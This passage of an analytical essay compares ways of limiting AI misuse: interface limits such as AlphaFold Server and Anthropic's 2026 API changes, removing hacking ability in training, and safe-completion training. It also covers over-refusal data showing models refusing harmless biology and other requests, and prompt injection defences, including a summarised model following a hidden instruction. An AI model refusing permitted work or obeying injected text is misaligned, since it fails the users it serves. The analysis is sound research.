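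This arrangement is now common. Anthropic, for example, provides its Claude models through an API and has kept changing what the API accepts, and it offers its Mythos models by invitation only. DeepMind applied the idea to biology, where a much narrower interface was possible.

### AlphaFold Server

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2024, predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other molecules and how they fit together. Most of its abilities are available through a free website, AlphaFold Server. A user enters a protein, DNA or RNA sequence and can add other components from a menu. The server returns a predicted structure and offers no way to ask how to do something.

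According to *AlphaFold Server*, a training page from the European Bioinformatics Institute, the menu covers common ions, chemical modifications and ligands, which are smaller molecules that bind to a protein. The ligands include chlorophyll and ATP, which carries energy in cells. Each user can run 30 jobs a day, and each job can contain at most 5,000 units. A unit is one building block of a protein, DNA or RNA, or one atom of a ligand.

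The menu mainly affects drug research. A chemist who has invented a molecule can't enter it to see how it would fit a protein, because it isn't on the menu. DeepMind limited drug-related predictions for a commercial reason, since its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, uses AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs.

As a separate biosecurity measure, the server may fail to run sequences that closely resemble certain restricted viral ones. In *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, Griffin, Howard and colleagues describe the plan as a trial in which DeepMind would block a small number of viral protein sequences and try to avoid blocking harmless ones. After consulting more than 50 experts, they had concluded that AlphaFold 3 didn't materially increase risk compared with other available tools, but they wanted to learn how to screen requests before more powerful biological models made screening necessary.

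The ligand menu permits only the molecules on a list, so DeepMind didn't have to think of every molecule it wanted to exclude. The viral filter blocks only what somebody has thought to list, plus whatever the software counts as similar. The menu is the stronger design, but it excludes far more legitimate work. If DeepMind had also limited proteins to a menu, the server would have been nearly useless to biologists, who often want a structure because nobody has studied that protein before.

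The viral filter has a drawback too, because it turns away a scientist developing a vaccine against one of the blocked viruses along with anyone who means harm. Both may find what they need elsewhere, since the public Protein Data Bank holds about 200,000 experimentally determined structures, including some from viruses. Griffin and colleagues announced the trial without results. They knew of no credible report of anyone trying to use an AI biology model to cause harm, so there was no known misuse for the filter to reduce.

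A third group of restrictions appears only in the terms of use. Users may not put the server's predictions into docking or screening software, which tests how well many molecules bind to a protein, or use them to train a similar model. The server can't enforce these restrictions after a user downloads a prediction, whereas the ligand menu restricts users whether or not they have read the terms.

DeepMind later released AlphaFold 3's code and made the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, available to academic researchers on request. People who run the model themselves aren't limited to the server's menu of ligands. DeepMind had little reason to object on safety grounds, since it had judged the model safe to release and had limited ligands for business reasons.

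AlphaFold Server is the clearest example of a model with a safe interface, but much of its safety comes from the model itself. The model takes sequences and returns structures, and Griffin and colleagues stress that it can't design a new protein. Any interface that made a chatbot this narrow would remove most of its uses.

### Faces and voices from a fixed list

A limit on outputs can be just as strict. Google's Cloud Vision API, which analyses images, includes a face-recognition feature. Shevlane reports that it works only for a particular set of celebrities and that Google also limits who can use it. Somebody who uploads a photograph of a stranger won't get a name, whatever reason they give, because the feature has no names of private people to return.

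The same limit stops an archivist from identifying villagers in an old photograph, or a blind person from finding out which relative is in a picture. It also doesn't protect the celebrities on the list. Shevlane gives no figures on how much misuse the limit prevented. They would be difficult to collect, because people rarely try to use a function that doesn't exist, which leaves the company few refused requests to count.

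A speech service could apply the same principle by offering only a fixed set of voices, recorded by actors who had agreed to it, with no function for copying a voice from a recording. A fraudster couldn't use it to imitate his neighbour's daughter, but he could still have a stock voice read out a fake call from the bank. The limit would also prevent someone about to lose their voice to an illness from using the service to preserve it. As with faces, the limit is effective against one well-defined harm, impersonating a particular person, regardless of anyone's intentions.

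### Changes to Anthropic's API in 2026

Anthropic's models accept text on any subject, so the company can't limit them to a fixed list of requests. But during 2026 it removed several ways of controlling how the models reply. Anthropic gives a different reason for each change, or none, so the changes don't appear to be a single safety programme.

Developers used to be able to send Claude the opening words of its own answer for the model to continue, which is called prefilling. For example, a program that needed a customer's name in a standard data format could supply the first few characters of that format, so that the model filled in the name without a polite opening sentence. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record that Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, doesn't support prefilling. They give no reason, so counting the change as a defence against misuse would be a guess.

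The drawback for developers is clearer. In the blog post *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, the developer ProAndMax complains that Anthropic removed the feature without a transition period and that programs using it in many places couldn't be fixed quickly. The post offers a small piece of software that turns each prefilled opening into an instruction to begin that way. This gets old programs running again, but the model can fail to follow an instruction, whereas the prefilled words were certain to be there. Anthropic's own alternative, structured outputs, holds the reply to a format that the developer defines. It is a good replacement for developers who wanted data, but less obviously so for those who wanted a letter with a particular first line.

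The second change affected tool calls. Developers could previously let Claude choose its tools, forbid all tools, or require it to call either some tool or a specific one. Since Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, only the first two options remain. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* explains that the model now always reasons before it acts. A forced call would skip that step, and the model would then reason inside the tool's arguments, which makes them worse. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists the same restriction, and Claude Fable 5.2 keeps both this restriction and the ban on prefilling.

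A program that has to save a summary of every document it processes could once force Claude to call the saving tool. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* tells developers to ask for the tool by name in the instructions and to turn on a setting that makes the arguments fit the required format. The format is still guaranteed, but the call now depends on the model, so careful developers have to write code to handle a missing call. They can still prevent actions by withholding a tool or forbidding tools altogether, and the limits on agents' tools in the previous section mostly depend on this kind of prevention.

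### Checks on edited conversations

Only the third change has a stated purpose related to misuse. Recent Claude models reason before they answer, and the API returns that reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block". Developers can ask for a readable summary, but starting with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the API never returns the raw text. To continue a conversation, the developer's program sends back the earlier messages and these blocks so the model can build on its previous reasoning.

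The API now checks that everything before a reasoning block is the same as when the model produced the block, including the developer's instructions, the list of tools and every earlier message. If anything has changed, the API rejects the request with an error or, if the developer prefers, drops the block so that the model answers without that part of its reasoning. The check resembles the one in crypto_box in that no model judges whether the edit was innocent.

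Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* gives the aim as making distillation harder. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which Anthropic forbids without permission. The company argues that a model trained this way can gain abilities it would otherwise lack, without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. In Shevlane's terms, making distillation harder is a control on reproduction. It also protects Anthropic's business, since a competitor could use distillation to avoid a great deal of research. The safety argument can hold even if Anthropic has other motives, but it depends on distilled models being both capable and poorly protected, and the help page offers no evidence on how often that happens.

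Anthropic introduced the check in stages:

| Model | Accounts created before 31 August 2026 | Newer accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Not enforced by default | Enforced |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Enforced | Enforced |

It began with new accounts because it saw the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse there. That suggests it has some way of measuring the abuse, but the announcement contains no figures from before or after the change.

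Anthropic acknowledges that editing a conversation has legitimate uses. A long-running agent fills its working memory, so many developers' programs replace old messages with a summary. Others insert a reminder before each step and remove it afterwards, or change the list of tools halfway through a task. All of these now fail the check. An image can also cause a failure if its web address returns a different picture the next time.

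Anthropic has provided a substitute for most of these edits. Its servers can summarise a conversation without breaking the check, a reminder can expire automatically after one turn, and a developer can add or remove tools by adding a message instead of changing earlier ones. Removing a password or personal detail that somebody pasted into the conversation by accident is harder. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Preserved thinking*, tells developers who delete such text to delete every later thinking block too, so this sensible precaution also deprives the model of that reasoning.

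The permitted practice of leaving old messages unchanged also saves money. When the beginning of a conversation stays the same, the API can reuse its earlier processing, and on Claude Fable 5.1 the repeated text costs 2.5% of the normal input price. Even a developer who has never heard of distillation therefore has a good reason to follow the practice. Curve25519 gives programmers a similar incentive.

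Some newer models also tie each thinking block to the account that created it or to a linked one. Anthropic does this partly to help keep any private information in the reasoning from people who obtain a shared or leaked transcript.

Because the raw reasoning is hidden, people outside Anthropic who want to know how the model reached an answer must rely on a summary, and no change to a developer's code can remove this limitation. Shevlane hoped structured access would allow outside study, for instance by letting researchers send the model's developer an analysis program to run on the model, and argued that limited access shouldn't mean secrecy. An interface that protects reasoning from copying also makes it harder to inspect, unless the model's developer gives researchers another way to study it.

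These changes limit the form of the conversation, where a program can decide exactly whether a rule has been broken. They do not restrict what a person can ask Claude to write. The fraudster's request passes every check because it is an ordinary first message with nothing edited.

### Removing an ability in training

If developers can't block a request, they can try to build a model that can't fulfil it. In an early attempt in 2019, OpenAI at first released only smaller versions of its GPT-2 model, believing they would be less useful for purposes such as writing fake news. This was very imprecise because, as Shevlane points out, the smaller versions were also worse at everything else.

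A more selective method is to remove particular material from the training data. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company reduced the model's offensive hacking abilities amid growing fears of AI-assisted attacks. Moonshot planned to publish the weights, so it couldn't rely on an API to control how people used the model.

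Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot scaled up its later training. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

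Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts and compared the two. The test asked each model to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, with up to three attempts per task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results, including those for the previous model and for a rival whose weights are also public:

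| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3, and a model that solves 81% of such tasks is still very useful to an attacker. The cuts probably removed so little because exploiting a flaw mostly takes general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. To write a working attack, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out where it goes wrong and test its ideas, much as a programmer does when fixing an ordinary bug.

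Moonshot wanted to avoid extending what freely available models could do, which is a more modest goal than making the model harmless. By that standard the cuts made a difference, since the uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's model on this test and the released one doesn't. Moonshot also says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

Among legitimate users, the limits mainly hurt people who defend software. Moonshot itself argues that open models help them, for example in checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the person then fixes or exploits it. Ordinary programming seems to have suffered little. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, although that doesn't show what K3.1 Pro would have scored without the limits.

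Unlike the other limits, removal stays with the model file, so it still applies when somebody runs the model on their own computer, at least until they retrain it. It also works the same way against a hostile user and a hidden instruction. But it doesn't give the guarantee that a menu does. AlphaFold Server never accepts a ligand that isn't on its list, while K3.1 Pro only fails somewhat more often than it otherwise would. Shevlane's example of medical diagnosis suggests why developers might hesitate to remove much more. A company that doesn't want its language model to diagnose patients could delete medical text from the training data, but he proposes vetting the users instead, which leaves the model's medical knowledge available for everything else.

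Of these cases, only Moonshot's has a published measurement of the limit's effect, and it measures ability rather than misuse. An attacker who wants a free model can choose DeepSeek's, which did better on the same test, so Moonshot's cuts alone have probably prevented few attacks. These cuts would matter more if other developers of open models made similar ones. Maier suggests that developers of both open and closed models could be asked for the same comparison with and without the removed data, which would at least show whether 9.5 points is a typical effect.

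## The case for judging the request and the user

A nurse and a poisoner could both ask a chatbot how much of a common sedative would stop a person's breathing. The nurse wants to stay well below that dose. If the developer had deleted this knowledge in training, as Moonshot did with hacking material, the model could not answer the nurse. A menu of permitted questions would have to include this one for everybody or for nobody. Supporters of judgement therefore argue that a fixed interface is wrong for a general-purpose model, because it treats identical requests the same way even though the harm depends on things outside the wording, such as who is asking and why.

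A model can take some of those things into account. The developer may have stated in its instructions that the chatbot serves a hospital ward, or the user may have complained earlier in the conversation that a rich uncle is still alive. But if the question comes with no context, the model can't tell the nurse from the poisoner either. The developer can train it to give an answer that is acceptable whoever is asking, or find out who is asking.

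### How models learn to refuse

Developers mostly teach refusals by example. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI, where they work, trained its reasoning model o3. The company starts with a written policy for each category of risk, such as privacy or illegal activity, and then goes through four steps:

1. It attaches the relevant policy to a user's request and tells a model to consult the policy, decide whether to comply or refuse, and answer accordingly.
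2. It records the model's reasoning and answer. A second model, which can also see the policy, discards the examples with unsafe answers.
3. It trains the new model on the recorded reasoning and answers, paired with the original requests but without the policy. The new model thereby learns to recall the policy and apply it unprompted.
4. It lets the model practise on many more requests and rewards it for refusing when it should.

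Judging the request and the user leads to a yes-or-no decision that depends heavily on what the user seems to want. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 for the electrical details of igniting a fireworks material from a distance. o3 answered in full when the question resembled an engineering exercise, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information. The difference in wording is poor evidence of what a user intends, so the two decisions are unlikely to both be right.

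### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI designed GPT-5, released in August 2025, to work out how much it can safely write and help up to that point. Earlier models had to guess whether the user was malicious, then choose between full help and none. OpenAI calls the new kind of response a safe completion. When asked the engineering version of the fireworks question, GPT-5 declined to supply the numbers but pointed to the professional safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier.

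The main change is in the last training step. One grading model gives each answer a safety score s between 0 and 1, and another gives it a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. An answer can earn helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering good alternatives and a clear explanation. The reward is the product

r = h × s

Some invented scores for answers to an ambiguous request show how this works:

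| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the user asked for, including dangerous detail | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A general explanation with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| A full answer that breaks the policy slightly | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Multiplying the scores gives a seriously unsafe answer zero, however helpful it is, and gives a bare refusal a low score, even though it is perfectly safe. But in the last row, an answer with a small safety breach scores higher than a fully safe one because it is much more helpful, a trade-off that a structural limit rules out.

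OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. The old version had the model refuse requests that sought or resembled instructions for wrongdoing. The new one bases the decision on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model can answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. A user's stated intent still counts, so the model refuses someone who announces a plan to blow up a building, even if it could otherwise provide the information.

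Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in a controlled experiment on two versions of a small reasoning model, which were meant to differ only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. For each pair, human reviewers read answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT requests related to illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled experiment, reviewers rated 90% of the answers safe with safe completions and 87% with refusal training. They found the safe completion more helpful in 53% of cases and the other answer more helpful in 30%. Safe completions were therefore more helpful without being less safe, though the gain in safety was small.

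The failures also became milder. On 620 requests related to biological risk, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. Still, on a set of requests chosen for being risky, reviewers judged about one in ten answers unsafe even from the better models. In the controlled experiment, safe completions did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were minor.

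*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work on answers that explain a refusal and suggest something safer. Its own method keeps the refusal but makes it more constructive.

### One task with three intentions

Tests of safe completions usually mix unrelated requests, so a model might score well by reacting to alarming topics or technical language. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a test that holds the task fixed and varies the intention. Each of its 115 sets of requests contains a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, at the same level of detail, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous version. The tasks cover seven kinds of harm, including fraud, hacking and dangerous substances.

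An AI grader marks each answer as safe or unsafe and scores its helpfulness. Uppaal and colleagues multiply the two, much as OpenAI does, so an unsafe answer counts for nothing. These are the resulting scores for some of the 20 models they tested, where 1 would mean a perfectly safe and perfectly helpful answer every time:

| Model | All three versions | Ambiguous version only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
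| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The scores in the first column are better than they look, because a model that helped perfectly with the harmless and ambiguous versions and flatly refused every malicious one would score only about 0.67. The ranking also deserves some caution, because the two models with the highest scores helped produce the test: GPT-5.4 wrote the requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tied with Gemini, graded the answers.

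Uppaal and colleagues also count the sets in which a model answers all three versions safely. Suppose a model gives 3 unsafe answers to the 30 requests in ten sets, so 90% of its answers are safe. It has handled nine of the ten sets safely if all three failures are in one set, but only seven if they are in three different sets. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar shares of safe answers, but GPT-5.4 handled more complete sets safely.

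The most surprising result concerns high-level answers, which OpenAI's method relies on for borderline requests. Uppaal and colleagues sorted the answers to ambiguous requests by type. Outright refusals were very rare. The others were:

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Share of these that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level discussion of the original request | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
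| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

An answer without step-by-step instructions can still reveal how something works or where its weak points are. The table shows that leaving out the steps isn't enough to make an answer safe. It doesn't prove that vagueness makes an answer more dangerous, since models may give vague answers to the riskiest requests. The safer approach was to change the task. For example, if somebody asks for a bank message that gets customers to confirm their passwords, a model could instead write one telling customers that the bank will never ask for a password, which would be useful to a real bank but not to a fraudster.

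The models were also inconsistent. On average, the answers to five wordings of the same ambiguous request were all safe in 53% of sets, all unsafe in 21%, and mixed in 25%. Uppaal and colleagues then showed each model the ambiguous requests it had answered unsafely, without its answers, and asked how one ought to respond. Some models still favoured an unrestricted answer. Others, notably GPT-5.4, often favoured limits or a refusal, although they had not responded that way themselves. A separate check before the answer goes out might catch some failures of the second kind.

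The test uses artificial requests, single questions and automated grading. When four people graded 120 answers from one model, the AI grader's harm scores for ambiguous requests differed from the human average by 0.78 on a scale of 0 to 3, while a single human's scores differed from the others' by 0.56. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 58% and 19% is large.

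### Harmless requests that models refuse

A model that relies on judgement can also fail by refusing honest users. Researchers measure this over-refusal with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. In the two tests described in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), the over-refusal rate is the share of such requests that a model refuses directly or indirectly.

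*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates from September 2026 for six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On XSTest, one of the older tests, the models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the requests. On FalseReject, a newer test with harder cases, they refused 15.2% to 45.2%. So developers have largely fixed the mistakes that the older tests cover, but models still make mistakes in less obvious cases.

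Those rates count only refusals the models wrote themselves. Anthropic also runs a filter that screens requests before they reach Opus 5. It blocked 794 of the 7,664 prompts in the study's wider pool, including 517 (nearly 9%) of the 5,914 that the original tests had labelled harmless. About half of all Opus 5's refusals came from this filter. Such a filter also judges requests, but it can only block them or let them through, so users whose requests are blocked don't get a safe completion.

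Biologists have had a harder time than most users. *RefusalBench* (May 2026) gave models 12 harmless biology prompts five times each. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 55 of the 60 trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 25. DeepSeek R1 refused nothing on the full test, which also includes riskier prompts. Twelve prompts is a small sample, and newer Claude models have since replaced these two. But refusing almost everything and refusing nothing both show little judgement, and a researcher who depends on one of these models may have no way to show that their purpose is legitimate.

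### Checking who is asking

One remedy is to verify the researcher. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose a system for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks. The system covers specialised biological models, which predict or design things like proteins and genomes. Developers would assign each tool one of four risk levels, from level 1 for a model that predicts whether two proteins interact to level 4 for a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and on new laboratory data about what their variants do.

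The checks depend on the risk level and on whether the user gets a copy of the model or only sends it requests through an API:

| Risk level | Use through an API | Full copy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Anyone | Identified, legitimate users |
| 3 (medium) | Identified, legitimate users | The same, with a reason to use the tool |
| 4 (high) | The same, with a reason to use the tool | The same, with a specific project that needs it |

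To identify a user, the developer would check an email address or phone number and look for a link to a relevant institution or group. Someone who needs a reason to use the tool would also have to confirm their identity, for instance in a video call, and show that they belong to the scientific community, perhaps through publications. For a specific project, the developer would examine the plans and might look at grant documents or contact a colleague.

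API users face lighter checks because the developer keeps control of the model, as Shevlane argued for structured access. A structural limit can therefore reduce the vetting needed. A student whom no institution vouches for could still use a level 2 tool through an API.

Some schemes already work roughly like this, including AlphaFold 3 with its public website and restricted weights. Carter and Butchello also describe a scheme that Microsoft set up with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. It covers data and software from a study of the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. Some of this material could help a person get past the screening, so the partners offer it in tiers. This lets other scientists check and build on the study while keeping the riskiest parts from the general public.

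*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) goes further and argues that for biological designs, judging the user works better than judging the output. Software can compare a new protein with known toxins, but it can't reliably predict whether an unfamiliar protein is harmful. Safe completions depend on a grader recognising dangerous answers, which is much harder when the answer is a new protein sequence.

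The model for this approach is banking law, which requires banks to know their customers and watch for suspicious payments. A researcher would apply for access through a university, company or laboratory, which would vouch for them and risk its own access if they misused the tool. The company hosting the tool would screen designs as they are produced and watch for suspicious patterns over time. If a registered vaccine developer generated sequences resembling influenza proteins, a reviewer would let the work continue. Similar sequences from someone registered to study mitochondria, the parts of cells that supply energy, would lead to a closer investigation because they don't match the registered purpose. A person, not software, would decide whether to suspend a user.

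Neither a fixed menu nor a chatbot answering an anonymous question can compare a request with the user's declared purpose. But this comparison can't do much about a dishonest scientist who works slowly and stays close to a plausible project, or about a state that sets up a front institution, as Feldman and colleagues acknowledge. It also stops working once people can download the model.

These schemes exclude people as well as uses. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy tend to favour established, wealthy institutions over newer and poorer ones, especially in the Global South. They suggest accepting a reasonable explanation where the usual evidence is missing, and one expert they interviewed wanted applications assessed by a person rather than an automated check. Feldman and colleagues are stricter, and see little reason for anyone outside an institution to have independent access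 to the most dangerous tools, although an institution could sponsor an outsider and take responsibility for them. They would also treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk, but a refusal could just as well mean that nobody there knows the applicant, or that the institution saw no benefit in being responsible for a stranger.

Feldman and colleagues' proposal to share lists of banned users among companies adds to this problem. It would stop a banned person from moving to another service, but a mistaken ban would also shut an innocent researcher out of every company that uses the list. They leave the appeals process to each company.

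Identity checks make most sense for tools with few legitimate users, nearly all of whom have an employer or a supervisor. A general chatbot's users are not such a group. The nurse could perhaps show a professional licence, but so could a nurse who wanted to poison someone, and a worried parent with the same question has no licence to show. The fraudster who wants a fake bank message has an ordinary email address, like any other customer.

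### Requests nobody foresaw

OpenAI's broader argument for judgement is in its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave. The company revised it on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that as models take more consequential actions, they have to understand what people intend and value as well as follow specific instructions, so that they can act sensibly in situations those instructions don't address.

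*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's passage on this idea. A model that follows only the literal instruction is least useful in the cases where users most need it, which are those they "did not fully anticipate". But a model that privately decides what people really want takes the choice away from them. The Spec's example is a user about to send an angry email. The model may point out that the user might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction as the user's decision.

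OpenAI relies on fixed rules as well as judgement. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) distinguishes hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults that they can change. It compares the Spec to a constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs interpretation, and argues that written rules remain necessary because intelligence alone doesn't settle questions of value. However, the model follows even the hard rules because of its training, so they aren't structural limits.

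Mowshowitz has a different complaint. He says many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. If he is right, the Spec gives the least guidance in the situations OpenAI wants it to prepare models for.

Supporters of structural limits object that judgement is probabilistic and varies between models. OpenAI's own figures support them. In tests covering the whole Spec, including tone and style as well as safety, GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. In *RefusalBench*, reframing the same biology prompts raised one Amazon model's refusal rate from 0.6% to 86.7%. Without TACIT's types, one model gave away secrets to openly malicious users much more often than the other did. The same code may therefore be much more or less safe after a developer switches models to save money.

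Judgement can also fail in situations where OpenAI recommends it, as it did in the Railway case. The revised Spec tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless explicitly told otherwise. This advice is sensible, but Railway's 48-hour delay protects the data even if the agent ignores it.

The reply is that a limit works only on the cases its designer had in mind. A list of forbidden requests, such as AlphaFold Server's viral filter, misses harmful ones nobody thought of, and a list of permitted requests, such as its ligand menu, shuts out good ones. This may be acceptable for a protein predictor. But people use a general-purpose model largely for requests that no designer could have listed. Only a system that considers each request as it arrives can help with the good ones and decline the bad ones, even if it sometimes gets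 them wrong.

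## Can dangerous uses be listed in advance?

Cryptographers can list most of the ways a key exchange can go wrong because they have an exact description of what it should do. X25519, the key exchange on Curve25519, takes two 32-byte strings, one secret and one public, and returns a third. The specification defines the right answer for every pair. A program fails if it returns anything else, or if an attacker can learn something about the secret from its timing or replies. Nobody needs to know who is running the program, or why, to decide whether it has failed.

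With a definition like that, people can look for failures one at a time. A tester can send the program a number from the twist or a point of order 8, compare the output with the specification, and then time the program on many keys. The list of pitfalls came from decades of broken software and was never complete, as Monero's coins and compiler-introduced leaks showed. But once somebody had described a pitfall, designers of later curves could remove it for all their users.

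The list also deliberately leaves out what users, including criminals, might do with a private conversation. Cryptographers ask only whether the function protects the people who use it. Anyone who wants to prevent deliberate misuse of an AI model has to ask what its users might do with it.

### Cancelling a booking and consulting a model

Programmers call a function's name, inputs and type of result its signature, which has nothing to do with digital signatures. In the airline test of TACIT, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a function with the signature

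cancelReservation(reservationId: String): Reservation

TACIT also has a function for consulting a second model:

chat(prompt: String, message: String): String

Both functions accept a String, which can be any text, but they use it differently. The first looks for a booking with that identifier and cancels nothing if no booking matches. A designer can therefore list what a call can do and how it can go wrong. The booking might belong to somebody else, the customer might have meant a different one, or the airline's rules might not allow a cancellation. Software can compare the booking with the customer's account, ask the customer to confirm it and look up the rules, all without judging the customer's motives.

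Nobody could list the dangerous uses of chat in advance. The prompt can ask for a translation, a diagnosis or a threatening letter, the message can be any document, and the result can be anything a model can write. The call does very little on the computer, and its important effects happen later, when somebody reads the answer.

If the message is classified, the answer is too, and the compiler controls where it can go. But the answer has the same type whether the second model summarises a contract correctly, leaves out the penalty clause or follows a hidden instruction to recommend signing. In all three cases the summary reaches the right person, who may then sign. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that their types guarantee safe operations, not correct answers. The hotel advertisement that one agent passed on to its user was a mild example of this problem.

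A full formal specification of what an agent should do would allow stronger checks, but Odersky and colleagues point out that precise specifications are often unavailable or impractical. They offer types as a lighter compromise.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine what happens when designers try to list acceptable requests for a text interface. Their example is a furniture shop's chatbot, which customers might trick into saying something embarrassing. One design uses a classifier to decide whether each message is about furniture. Because it classifies the message as a whole, it may let through an unrelated question that comes with a question about sofas. A stricter design compares each message with a list of expected requests and carries out only close matches. An attacker may still fool the comparison, but can then only trigger a request on the list, which is presumably safe. But this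 chatbot also turns away honest customers whose requests nobody thought to list.

### Why models have no parameterised query

Parameterised queries ended most SQL injection without anyone having to list the dangerous inputs. They work because a database carries out instructions but only stores data or uses it in a query.

In December 2025, David C warned developers not to expect a similar cure for prompt injection. A language model only predicts the next word or piece of a word from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can mark some of the text as data, or train the model to prioritise their own instructions. Both make attacks harder, but the underlying technology doesn't distinguish instructions from data. Blocking known phrases is a particularly poor defence because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways.

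Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put a similar argument into mathematics. A model first turns each word into a list of numbers, and a given word gets the same numbers whether it comes from the developer or from a stranger's web page. Suppose a detector sees one such representation and has to say which source it came from, when both are equally likely. Its lowest possible error rate is

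½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the representations from the two sources are. If they never overlap, TV is 1 and the detector can be perfect. If they are identical, TV is 0 and the detector can only guess. At 0.9, even the best detector is wrong 5% of the time.

Pant and colleagues then consider decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or allow a tool call, that should depend on what the untrusted text means and not on how it is encoded. They conclude that no defence inside a model of this kind can guarantee this, partly because training covers a finite number of examples and the same content can be written in infinitely many ways.

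The argument is weaker than its title suggests. The representations of instructions and data clearly overlap for single words, since "the" appears in both. But a model's later layers combine each word with its context, and Pant and colleagues assume that the representations overlap there too. This part of the argument wouldn't apply to a model that learned to keep them completely separate. The result also rules out only a guarantee against attacks and doesn't establish how often they succeed.

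The theorem doesn't apply when something outside the model decides whether to allow a tool call, and David C recommends building systems that way. A "confused deputy" is a program that an attacker tricks into using its authority on the attacker's behalf, and David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Developers should assume that the trick will sometimes work, ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools, and limit the damage with deterministic safeguards, meaning software that applies fixed rules without consulting a model.

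One such rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model should have only an outside party's privileges while it handles that party's text. A stranger who emails a company can't delete its customer records, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. David C suggests that if the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model.

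Developers have nothing that works like a parameterised query for the text entering a model, so the comparison with databases fails there. It still holds for the model's tool calls, because each call has a name and separate arguments that software can check regardless of what led the model to produce them. Designers can often list what a misled agent would be able to do, even though they can't list all the texts that might mislead it.

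### Harmful uses of harmless text

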